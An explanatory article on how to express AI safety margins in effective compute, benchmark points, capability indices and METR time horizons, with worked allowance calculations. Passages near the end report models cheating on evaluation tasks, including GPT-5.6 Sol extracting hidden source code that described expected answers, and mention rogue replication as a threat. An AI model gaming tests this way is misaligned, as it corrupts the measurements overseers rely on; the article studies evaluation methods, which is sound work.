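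A rule based on effective compute needs to name its reference algorithm, because the choice could decide whether a trigger like Anthropic's old fourfold one requires a test. Suppose a developer trains a new model with the same recipe as the last one and three times the physical compute. Relative to its predecessor, the model has three times the effective compute, which is below the trigger. But the advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year as physical compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so a threefold increase in physical compute widens that advantage by a factor of about 1.46. With LSTMs as the reference, effective compute has therefore risen by a factor of 3 × 1.46, or about 4.4, and the rule requires a test.

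### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Until recently, nearly all training compute went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. The share was 90–99% when the EU was drafting its AI Act, according to an article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Developers have since added large amounts of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and teaches it to reason at length before replying.

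An early example is o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024 and probably built on GPT-4o. In its high-effort setting, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess is that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning models improved as much on GPQA and two mathematics tests as they would have with roughly ten times the pre-training compute. On these estimates, effective training compute grew about tenfold, while the number of training operations grew at most 1.1-fold.

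Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, creates a similar mismatch. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Counting only the student's training operations leaves out the much larger run that made its skill possible.

Effective compute can cover such cases if a developer works backwards from a model's performance and estimates the size of the ordinary training run that would have matched it. But the figure then depends on a test score and an assumed curve relating compute to performance, so any fault in the test carries over. This loses much of the unit's appeal, which was that the developer fixed the count in advance and an auditor could verify it.

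Inference (computation at run time) further weakens the link between training compute and capability, because a user can make up for a smaller training run by letting the model think longer. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, described several such tradeoffs before reasoning models existed. Their rule of thumb was that one to two orders of magnitude more inference can replace about one order of magnitude of training compute.

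*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) checks the rule against public results for newer models. It groups models by estimated training compute, averages the ten best scores at each level of token use (tokens are the word fragments a model writes), and finds how many tokens each group needs to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models with a tenth of the training compute reportedly needed about 25 times as many tokens (1.4 orders of magnitude more) to match the larger ones. The token counts given for the comparison, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ only 14-fold (about 1.2 orders of magnitude), but both ratios fit the older rule.

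On questions like these, a tenfold margin in training compute may not be enough if a user is willing to pay for 14 to 25 times as many tokens. Extra tokens can make up for less training compute only up to a point, because scores level off, and the effect varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one of which had about nine times the training compute of the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from additional tokens on a scientific programming test, but the smaller one gained more on a test of tool-using agents. There is little data, and the training compute figures for most closed models are outside estimates. A developer can avoid part of the problem by increasing the number of tokens used in testing until scores stop improving, which leaves less of the effect for the allowance to cover.

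### Noise and elicitation shortfall on a fitted curve

Measurement noise and the elicitation shortfall come in points on a test. The only way to turn them into multiples of compute is through a fitted scaling curve, which relates scores on that test to training compute. Lifland and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve of this kind to the results of eleven models on HumanEval, a programming test. Its steepness corresponds to about 1.16 logits for every tenfold increase in compute. On a 50-task test with the same curve, the conversions would be:

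| Error or gap in the score | In logits | As a multiple of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error at a score of 50% | 0.28 | 1.7 |
| Standard error at a score of 93% | 0.55 | 3.0 |
| Shortfall of 8 points, from 50% to 58% | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| Shortfall of 8 points, from 85% to 93% | 0.85 | 5.4 |

The same eight points correspond to 1.9 times the compute in the middle of the scale and 5.4 times near the top, where the curve flattens. In compute terms, a 95% interval around a score of 93% would extend by a factor of more than 8 in each direction, so the noise in one small test could exceed Anthropic's entire original sixfold buffer.

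The curve is also uncertain. In the HumanEval data, PaLM scored 26% with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while GPT-3.5 scored 48% with an estimated 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two models used similar amounts of training compute, but on the fitted curve the difference in their scores corresponds to almost 7 times as much compute. A dangerous-capability test may have no curve to fit, because if every earlier model scored zero, the results don't show how fast scores rise with compute.

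### A forecast of enhancement gains

A margin also has to cover enhancements that nobody has invented yet. As part of SaferAI's work on risk assessment, Lifland and colleagues tried to estimate how fast enhancements accumulate, and so how much more capable a model would become in the years after someone released or stole it. They collected gains for methods published between 2020 and 2023 and reduced them to what they thought the gains would be on an average task. For example, they reduced the gain for the web-browsing tool WebGPT from 20 on question answering to 8 overall, because it helps with only some kinds of task.

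They then had to decide how well the methods combine. Within each of five categories, such as tools or prompting, they discounted a new method by raising its gain to a power below 1. Chain-of-thought prompting, with a gain of 3 and a power of 0.5, lifted the total for prompting from 26 to 45. To combine the categories, they counted the largest total in full, raised the second largest to the power 0.6, the third to 0.36, and so on, then multiplied the results. Their category totals for late 2023 were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. Multiplying these without the discounts would give more than 800 million, while their formula gives about 45,000.

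The resulting trend was about one order of magnitude a year, with a low estimate of 0.6 if methods combine poorly and a high estimate of 1.6 if they combine well. For a model that stays in use for six months after its last test, the low and high estimates amount to factors of 2 and 6.3.

Lifland and colleagues describe the work as full of guesses and ask readers not to take the rate too seriously. Many of the methods use more computation at run time, which makes the rate too high for a user with a fixed budget. Methods that Lifland and colleagues missed or could not quantify make it too low, and they assume that these errors roughly cancel. Their data also end before the first reasoning models. They had come to think that the compute-equivalent gain has serious flaws, especially over longer periods, when it becomes unclear what "the same model with more compute" would mean. They recommend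 that future work test combinations of enhancements on a fixed model and directly forecast its scores on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities.

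## Benchmark points and combined capability scales

Lifland and colleagues ended up recommending forecasts of benchmark scores, which are in the unit testers already use for their results. A percentage point is one more success per hundred attempts. Without a scaling curve, testers can see that a better agent raised a score from 30% to 38%, and can estimate how much the score would change with another sample of tasks.

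### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024 METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried to measure how far better elicitation could raise a score. Its example testing protocol called for a safety margin to cover later improvements by the developer before the next round of tests, or by outsiders, who might have stolen the model. To roughly estimate the size of these improvements, METR built a series of agents, each a language model with a program that lets it act repeatedly, and ran them all on the same 195 tasks.

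The tasks belonged to 12 families and included building a simple web server, repairing faulty servers, solving two very easy hacking exercises, answering science questions and making rough numerical estimates. METR picked tasks it expected to be neither trivial nor hopeless for the agents of the time. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point scores had leveled off.

The simplest agent could only run commands and short Python programs. It succeeded on 5% of the tasks with GPT-4's base model, even though METR had added a demonstration to the prompt. It succeeded on 30% with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had post-trained (trained further to follow instructions). METR gives the gain as 26 percentage points, presumably from unrounded scores. METR's best agent gained about as much from switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

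METR then kept the June 2023 model and improved the agent. It added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the final version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. These changes raised the score by another 8 points, to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. But the 26 points may be too high, because METR spent only a day or two on prompting the base model. The 8 points may be too low, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service and because few of the tasks tested dangerous capabilities, where OpenAI may have left more room for easy improvement. METR also developed its techniques mainly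 on GPT-4 before applying them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which may have exaggerated the step between the two models and so made the effect of better elicitation look smaller by comparison.

### Sampling error

For a score p on n independent tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For METR's 30% on 195 tasks:

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 195) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points

A 95% interval extends about 6.4 points either way. METR reported ±6 points, which it calculated by repeatedly resampling its own tasks. The formula behind the 6.4-point figure assumes that results on different tasks are independent. Results on tasks from the same family may be correlated, in which case the 195 tasks provide less information than 195 independent tasks would.

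A gain includes the errors in both scores. The standard error at 38% is about 3.5 points. If the two errors are independent, the gain has a standard error of about 4.8 points, and its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 17. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might narrow the interval. A developer shouldn't enter zero as the allowance just because the interval includes it, since the data fit a gain of 16 points as well as they fit no gain.

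### Floors, ceilings and flawed questions

Benchmark points are poor at distinguishing models near the top or bottom of a test's range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which OpenAI's first GPT model and the much more capable GPT-2 would both score 0%. At the other end, the reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a thousand questions of similar difficulty can detect small differences only between models near that level. Spreading the same questions over many levels covers more models but leaves fewer questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

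When a benchmark includes impossible tasks, the highest achievable score is below 100%. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn 898 known software flaws into working attacks that run the attacker's code. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the benchmark's creators estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws allow such an attack. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as the maximum score. On this estimate, a model that scores 60% can gain only 5 more points, rather than 40.

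The same article describes how saturation misled people in 2026. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview as a leap in hacking ability, and skeptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about the same on a range of cyber benchmarks. Some of those comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Many of the benchmarks were also close to saturated, so even the stronger version could not score much higher. Two newer tests, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, showed the gap. A developer who measured growth in points on the older tests would have set a small allowance for a large improvement. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that benchmarks typically saturate within one to three years.

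Points from different tests also can't go into one sum. In its system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic sets a separate level of concern for each biology test:

| Test | Level of concern | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | above 0.80 | 0.802 and 0.872 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.59 |
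| Designing DNA that evades screening | 10 of 10 pathogens, each on at least one screening method | 7 of 10 |

The model is 37 points above the level on the image questions, barely above it on one virology task, and three pathogens short of it on the last test. These figures don't show how many points on one test equal a point on another.

### One scale from many benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025 by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates that exchange rate statistically. It places models and benchmarks on one scale with the equation

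score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α determines how quickly the score changes as C moves away from D. The slope is steeper for benchmarks whose questions are closer to equal in difficulty.

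The researchers collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They then fitted C, D and α to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, because other models' scores on both benchmarks show which is harder. The data contain no release dates, training compute or task lengths.

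The scores don't determine where zero lies or how large a unit is. Adding 5 to every C and D leaves every difference C − D unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. They also stay the same if every C and D is doubled and every α is halved. The researchers fixed both the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, but sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, only differences between values are meaningful.

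The researchers suggest reading a difference as a fraction of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 to make the numbers easier to picture. For example, o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between those two models.

### From a score gain to a change in C

Taking the logit of both sides of the equation gives α(C − D), so a change in score on one benchmark converts to a change in capability as follows:

change in C = (logit of new score − logit of old score) / α

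Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives slopes for two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has one of 0.21. The first two rows below show how METR's gain and standard error would convert if they had come from these benchmarks. The third row shows the same 8 points closer to the ceiling.

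| Change or error | In logits | Index points on WeirdML | Index points on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from 30% to 38% | 0.36 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Standard error of 3.3 points at 30% | 0.16 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Gain from 80% to 88% | 0.61 | 7.6 | 2.9 |

These figures can also be used to check whether a tool raises general capability. If a tool raised a model's general capability by 4.5 index points, it would lift a score of 30% on ARC-AGI to about 52%. A tool that lifts both benchmarks from 30% to 38% has therefore not added a fixed amount to C. It helps more with some kinds of task than others, which a developer could not detect by testing it on a single benchmark.

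The fitted data can't show how much tools add, because the researchers deliberately left out most of the relevant results. They excluded agent programs built for a particular benchmark, and where a model had several scores under different settings, they kept the highest. This makes sense for ranking models, but it means the scale was fitted to models with varying amounts of elicitation. A developer therefore has to measure the shortfall and later enhancements separately before converting them.

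The conversion also depends on the S-shape of the curve. The researchers also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores held back from the fit about as well in cross-validation (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-curve). On the straight line, a rise of 8 points represents the same change in capability anywhere on the test. On the S-curve, it represents 1.7 times as much starting from 80% as from 30%. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that modeling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ scores. The near tie between the two curves supports him. The choice of curve matters least for tests on which models score well away from 0% and 100%, where the curves differ less.

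### Is one number enough?

The equation gives each model a single capability. Its creators acknowledge that this is false but defend it as a useful simplification, and it predicts scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, only a little lower between categories (0.68) than within them (0.79). Some of this correlation comes from mixing old, weak models with new, strong ones. Benchmarks would probably correlate less across models released in the same month.

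Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for differences between models that a single number does not capture. This method finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores, called components, that account for as much of the variation as possible. The first component gave positive weight to every benchmark listed and captured about half the variation. The second, which was only borderline significant, gave high scores to models that do well at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and badly at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models. The broader study of benchmarks by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind describes this second component as strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

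Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models still did better at software engineering than expected from their general index values, although their shortfall in mathematics may be narrowing.

There are two explanations for why one number predicts so much. Models may have a single underlying ability that improves everything when it rises, or developers may work on many separate abilities at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, but the consequences for a safety allowance differ. If the second explanation is right, a developer could start or stop training a model in biology, and the index would no longer track the dangerous skill. Epoch AI's article presents the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the second explanation.

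Other researchers disagree about how many abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies of language models' results, one that found three underlying factors and one that found a single factor. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, fits four axes, covering abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicts scores withheld from the fit much better than a one-axis version does. But the data also include human test-takers, who find many of the puzzles easy and the science questions hard, so some of the improvement may come from differences between people and machines. Only 6% of the score table is filled, and the lab got a consistent set of axes only after adding assumptions about how humans rank and how successive AI models improve. Even then, four of the ten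 runs placed the human groups differently.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the single number. The equation uses only each benchmark's average score, so splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty makes its questions count about twice as much. Suppose a model's coding score implies a capability of 150, its mathematics score implies 140, and the two tests are equally informative. The fitted value is then about 145, but splitting the coding test raises it to about 147, although no answer has changed. A domain with many published benchmarks therefore gets more weight, whether or not it matters more for safety.

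The newest benchmarks cause a more dangerous error. Few models have scored well on them, so most of the data lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where very different difficulties predict almost the same score. The researchers think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these tests. A developer who defines the capability threshold as a 50% score on a new, hard test would then place the threshold too high on the scale, making the margin look wider than it is.

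### The Epoch Capabilities Index today

By June 2026 the public index combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI originally searched for one best set of values but has since switched to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model and benchmark. It publishes the average with a 90% credible interval. To receive a value, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for each test's range, so it can't enter the index on saturated tests alone.

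The scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty because Epoch AI fixes them at 130 and 150. Every other interval describes a model's position relative to those two. It covers uncertainty in the fit, but not uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks, the assumption that the benchmarks measure a single ability, or capabilities the testers failed to elicit.

A model's value may also shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again, because Epoch AI refits all the models together when new results arrive. A company that wrote a threshold of 160 into its policy would have to name the edition of the index, or define the threshold by its distance from particular models and recalculate it after each refit.

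### A general scale and a narrow danger

A general index can express an allowance for a dangerous skill as long as that skill improves in step with the model's other skills. Fine-tuning for a single purpose breaks that link. Suppose an index averages eight equally informative benchmarks, one of them in biology, and someone fine-tunes a model so that only its biology result improves, by the equivalent of 16 index points. The index rises by about 2. If the model started 10 points below the biology threshold, it has now crossed it, but the index still shows a margin of 8. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may receive low values despite being very capable in their field.

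One remedy is to build a scale from tests of the dangerous skill itself. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* provides versions of its capability index for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity. The general index contains almost no cyber tests, so the cyber version adds 34. It can show that a model is unusually good at hacking for its general capability, but it can't supply a growth allowance, because Epoch AI scales each domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. A growth rate taken from the cyber version would mostly repeat the general one.

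The cyber scale also mixes levels of effort. In the June 2026 version, most tests measured success on a single attempt, but in OpenAI's simulated networks a model succeeded if any of its 16 attempts did. If every model gets the same 16 attempts, the fit treats that test as easier, so the resulting capability doesn't correspond to an attacker with any particular number of attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead measures cyber capability by the length of tasks that models can complete.

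Epoch AI lists no biology version of its Capabilities Index. The science axis in *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* draws heavily on the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons. The best model in the paper's data scores 0.875 on the biology part, and human experts score 0.605. Every model since 2023 is above every human group on the science axis, so the axis is little use for judging how close a model is to helping someone build a weapon. The paper attributes the models' lead more to breadth of recall than to research skill.

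Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 describes two models that had similar test scores but may have differed in dangerous skill. On the automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as the company's stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, or slightly better. Anthropic's own capability index also rated the two as similar, according to the commentator thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*. Anthropic then gave both models 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to plan and run a protein-design project with a goal of 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and nothing in another, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 more capable for novel biological and chemical weapons, partly because of this experiment. Three runs are limited evidence, but they tested sustained work, which the shorter tests couldn't.

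### Anthropic's index and the question of acceleration

Anthropic uses an index of this kind to track its own pace of progress. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of the method, reports that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, joined to Epoch AI's public data. Few results link the two sets, so its values aren't comparable with the public ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 discusses the index in its section on AI research, where the threshold concerns a doubling of the rate of progress.

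The method compares the slope of the index over time before and after a possible break. In its card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a straight line to eight of its earlier leading models. Claude Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the line. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above it, which Anthropic considered within the error of the old trend. One model far above the line could be the start of a faster trend or a single jump, and telling them apart requires results from later models.

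Such tests can report an acceleration that didn't happen. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried its detection method on artificial data in which progress never sped up, and the method still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period covered. Anthropic's procedure differs, so its error rate may too, but a line through eight models could easily be affected by chance.

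Even correctly detecting an acceleration wouldn't identify its cause. On real data, the same researchers found that capability rose 1.95 times as fast after the spring of 2024 as before. The change came several months before the rise of reasoning models, so they may not be the cause. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. It also placed the model below the threshold for a separate reason, which was that Opus 5 wasn't close to substituting for Anthropic's researchers, especially the senior ones.

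## The length of task a model can complete

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a professional two hours. The model usually finishes much sooner, and the figure doesn't mean that it can work unattended for two hours. A time horizon relates capability to something outside the data, human working time, whereas a value of 150 on a capability index only places a model relative to other models.

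### METR's 2024 protocol

The protocol that accompanied METR's GPT-4 experiment in March 2024 tests whether a model could carry out harmful projects on its own. METR wanted a continuous and "evenly-spaced" measure of dangerous capability instead of a single tripwire. Developers could then use the measure to express safety buffers, study how dangerous capability grows with compute, and forecast the effect of changes to a model.

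The protocol sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level L holds tasks of 4^L to 4^(L+1) minutes, so tasks in each level take about four times as long as those in the level below. The last column shows a model's results from one of METR's invented examples.

| Level | Human time | Example of a task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | Very quick coding task | 100% |
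| 1 | 4–15 minutes | Small debugging problem | 94% |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | Repairing a Linux server | 80% |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | Building a plausible phishing site | 50% |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | Replicating a machine-learning paper | 10% |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | Finding duplicate payments across currencies and time zones | 0% |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | Writing a worm that turns a network into a botnet | 0% |

The tester averages the success rates within each level, adds up the averages to get a total L, and converts it to hours:

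H = 4^L / 60

Here L is 3.34 and H is about 1.7 hours. A model that solved everything in levels 0 to 2 and nothing above would have L = 3 and H = 64 minutes, the task length above which it fails. Raising the success rate in any one level by ten percentage points adds 0.1 to L and lengthens the horizon by 15%. Each level has the same weight however many tasks it contains, so METR could add tasks without resetting every threshold.

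The even spacing comes from the scoring rule, which METR had doubts about. METR conceded that a rise from 0% to 10% on a task should count for more than a rise from 70% to 80%. It also warned about models that fail many short tasks but complete some month-long ones. Its example of such a model has a horizon of 2.8 hours, which METR would consider misleading.

To decide whether an action such as releasing a model is safe, the developer measures the model's score, raises it to account for further scaling, better elicitation and other likely changes, and compares the result with a threshold. This puts the safety margin in a common unit, but METR supplied few of the numbers. It pointed to its rough GPT-4 results for elicitation and suggested that similar experiments could show how the horizon grows with effective compute. To set the threshold, the developer would have to choose an acceptable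 probability of catastrophe and estimate how dangerous an agent with a given score would be.

METR did not think it could defend a full table of scores and precautions, so it offered one deliberately cautious bound. If a model's horizon was below one hour, keeping it, deploying it or scaling it up to as much as four times the effective compute seemed unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. The bound includes a growth allowance, but METR did not say how much a fourfold scale-up would lengthen the horizon.

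METR also said that nobody had tested whether the measure rises smoothly with effective compute or matches expert judgments of danger. It called human hours "not a great metric" of how hard a task is for models, but chose them because they are fairly objective and allow cost comparisons between people and models, and because a model that makes occasional errors should fail more often on longer tasks.

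The one-hour bound was useful for about a year. In early 2025, METR estimated a horizon of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using a different formula.

### From success rates to a horizon

METR introduced that formula in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The current version, which METR (2026) released in January, uses 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It uses expert estimates where it has no valid human times, which is the case for 29% of the tasks according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

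logit of success rate = β(ln h − ln t)

Here, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For example, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These two horizons imply a β of about 0.82. The curve predicts 64% success on tasks of 1 hour 21 minutes and 36% on tasks of 5 hours 24 minutes.

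Only the ratio of h to t matters in this formula, which makes a doubling the natural step. Doubling a model's horizon has the same effect on its predicted success as halving the length of every task. An extra hour has no such fixed meaning, since it would lengthen a ten-minute horizon sevenfold and a ten-hour horizon by only 10%. A margin in this unit is therefore a number of doublings:

margin = log₂(threshold ÷ measured horizon)

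A model with a horizon of 2.5 hours is three doublings below a threshold of 20 hours. If a developer allows one doubling for elicitation shortfall and one and a half for growth, half a doubling remains.

METR fits a separate β for each model, so a doubling can be worth more logits for one model than for another. But when METR (2026) compared alternative curves in March, a single β for all models gave the best predictions for tasks left out of the fit. With a shared β, every doubling adds the same number of logits, and the formula has the structure of the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty.

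The 50% and 80% horizons are not independent, because both come from one curve with two parameters. METR showed this by altering the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer flattened to fit failures on easy tasks. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A developer who watched only the 50% horizon could mistake this improvement for a decline.

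A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours and always failed another third. A model could therefore reliably complete some harmful tasks of that length. A 99% horizon would be more informative for work that needs high reliability, but METR (2026) estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

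### METR's assessments of three OpenAI models

METR has used the horizon to judge whether OpenAI's models could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or could survive on their own outside human control, a danger it calls rogue replication. OpenAI summarized the GPT-5 assessment in the model's August 2025 system card. METR measured a horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. It considered both dangers unlikely "with some margin", and expected them to remain so after a further improvement no larger than that from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5.

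That improvement lengthened the horizon from 1 hour 30 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes, or 0.6 doublings. It is awkward to use as a growth allowance because the developer can't tell whether a model is within the allowance until that model has been built and tested. In its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report that November, METR acknowledged that such a definition is circular and switched to a fixed period of six months, assuming no exceptional breakthrough or increase in compute.

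The second report measured 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and then checked for underestimation:

| Treatment of the results | 50% horizon | Doublings above the main estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2h 42m | – |
| Leaving out 7 faulty tasks | 3h 28m | 0.36 |
| Counting cheating as success | 3h 48m | 0.49 |
| Both changes | 5h 15m | 0.96 |

The separate effects add up to 0.85 doublings, close to the 0.96 that METR found for both together. In minutes, they add up to 112, but the actual combined rise was 153. Doublings are therefore the better unit for adding these two corrections, though a small interaction between them remains.

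When METR tried other agent software, OpenAI's own Codex program did worse than METR's, with an estimated horizon below an hour. The choice of software could therefore change the result by more than a factor of 2.7, or 1.4 doublings, although METR couldn't run the two programs on exactly the same tasks. Extra computation at run time mattered less. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt but saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

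To estimate growth, METR repeatedly resampled its data to produce plausible pairs of a starting horizon and a growth rate. It dated each starting point 60 days earlier, in case OpenAI had been using equally capable models internally before release. It projected each pair forward and took the 97.5th percentile, which was 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. Drawing both numbers from the same resample accounts for noise and uncertainty about growth without assuming the worst case for both at once. METR thought most reasonable versions of the projection would stay below 20 hours.

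It considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for either danger, but did not say what horizon would be long enough. It reasoned partly that models do better on benchmarks than in messier settings. Agents that solved many hour-long programming tasks still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. The total allowance from 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours is 2.9 doublings, and the unused margin beyond 20 hours has no stated size.

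METR did not include the underestimation checks in its projection. Multiplying 13 hours 25 minutes by the combined correction of 1.94 gives about 26 hours, which is above the 20-hour ceiling. The combined correction is severe, since it counts cheating as success and METR looked for faulty tasks only among failures. Even so, corrections too small to matter for today's model can matter once a developer combines them with the other allowances.

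By March 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, approaching the projection. The comparison is loose because the projection covered only OpenAI's models, and METR had meanwhile changed its set of tasks, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

The method broke down with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) detected more cheating than it had in any public model tested with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

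| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

The lowest and highest estimates are more than 4.5 doublings apart, so the choice of scoring rule alone could use up more than the entire allowance in the previous report. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based this conclusion on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities, and no longer on the time horizon.

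### Measurement noise in doublings

Even without cheating, METR's intervals have often extended a factor of two in each direction, which is one doubling either way. METR's March 2026 review examined several causes:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent 50% horizons | In doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | ±1 |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to −0.6 |
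| Leaving out public tasks, for Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% lower | −0.7 |
| Errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower, possibly 0–60% | −0.5, possibly 0 to −1.3 |

METR wrote the review after removing a penalty in its software that had mistakenly made the fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or 0.3 doublings. Most of the alternatives also give shorter horizons, so the published ones may be too long, which is less worrying for safety than if they were too short. The choice of tasks, which METR considers the most important source of uncertainty, can raise or lower the estimate.

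Errors in the human times matter most for the longest tasks. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are more likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite had measured human times.

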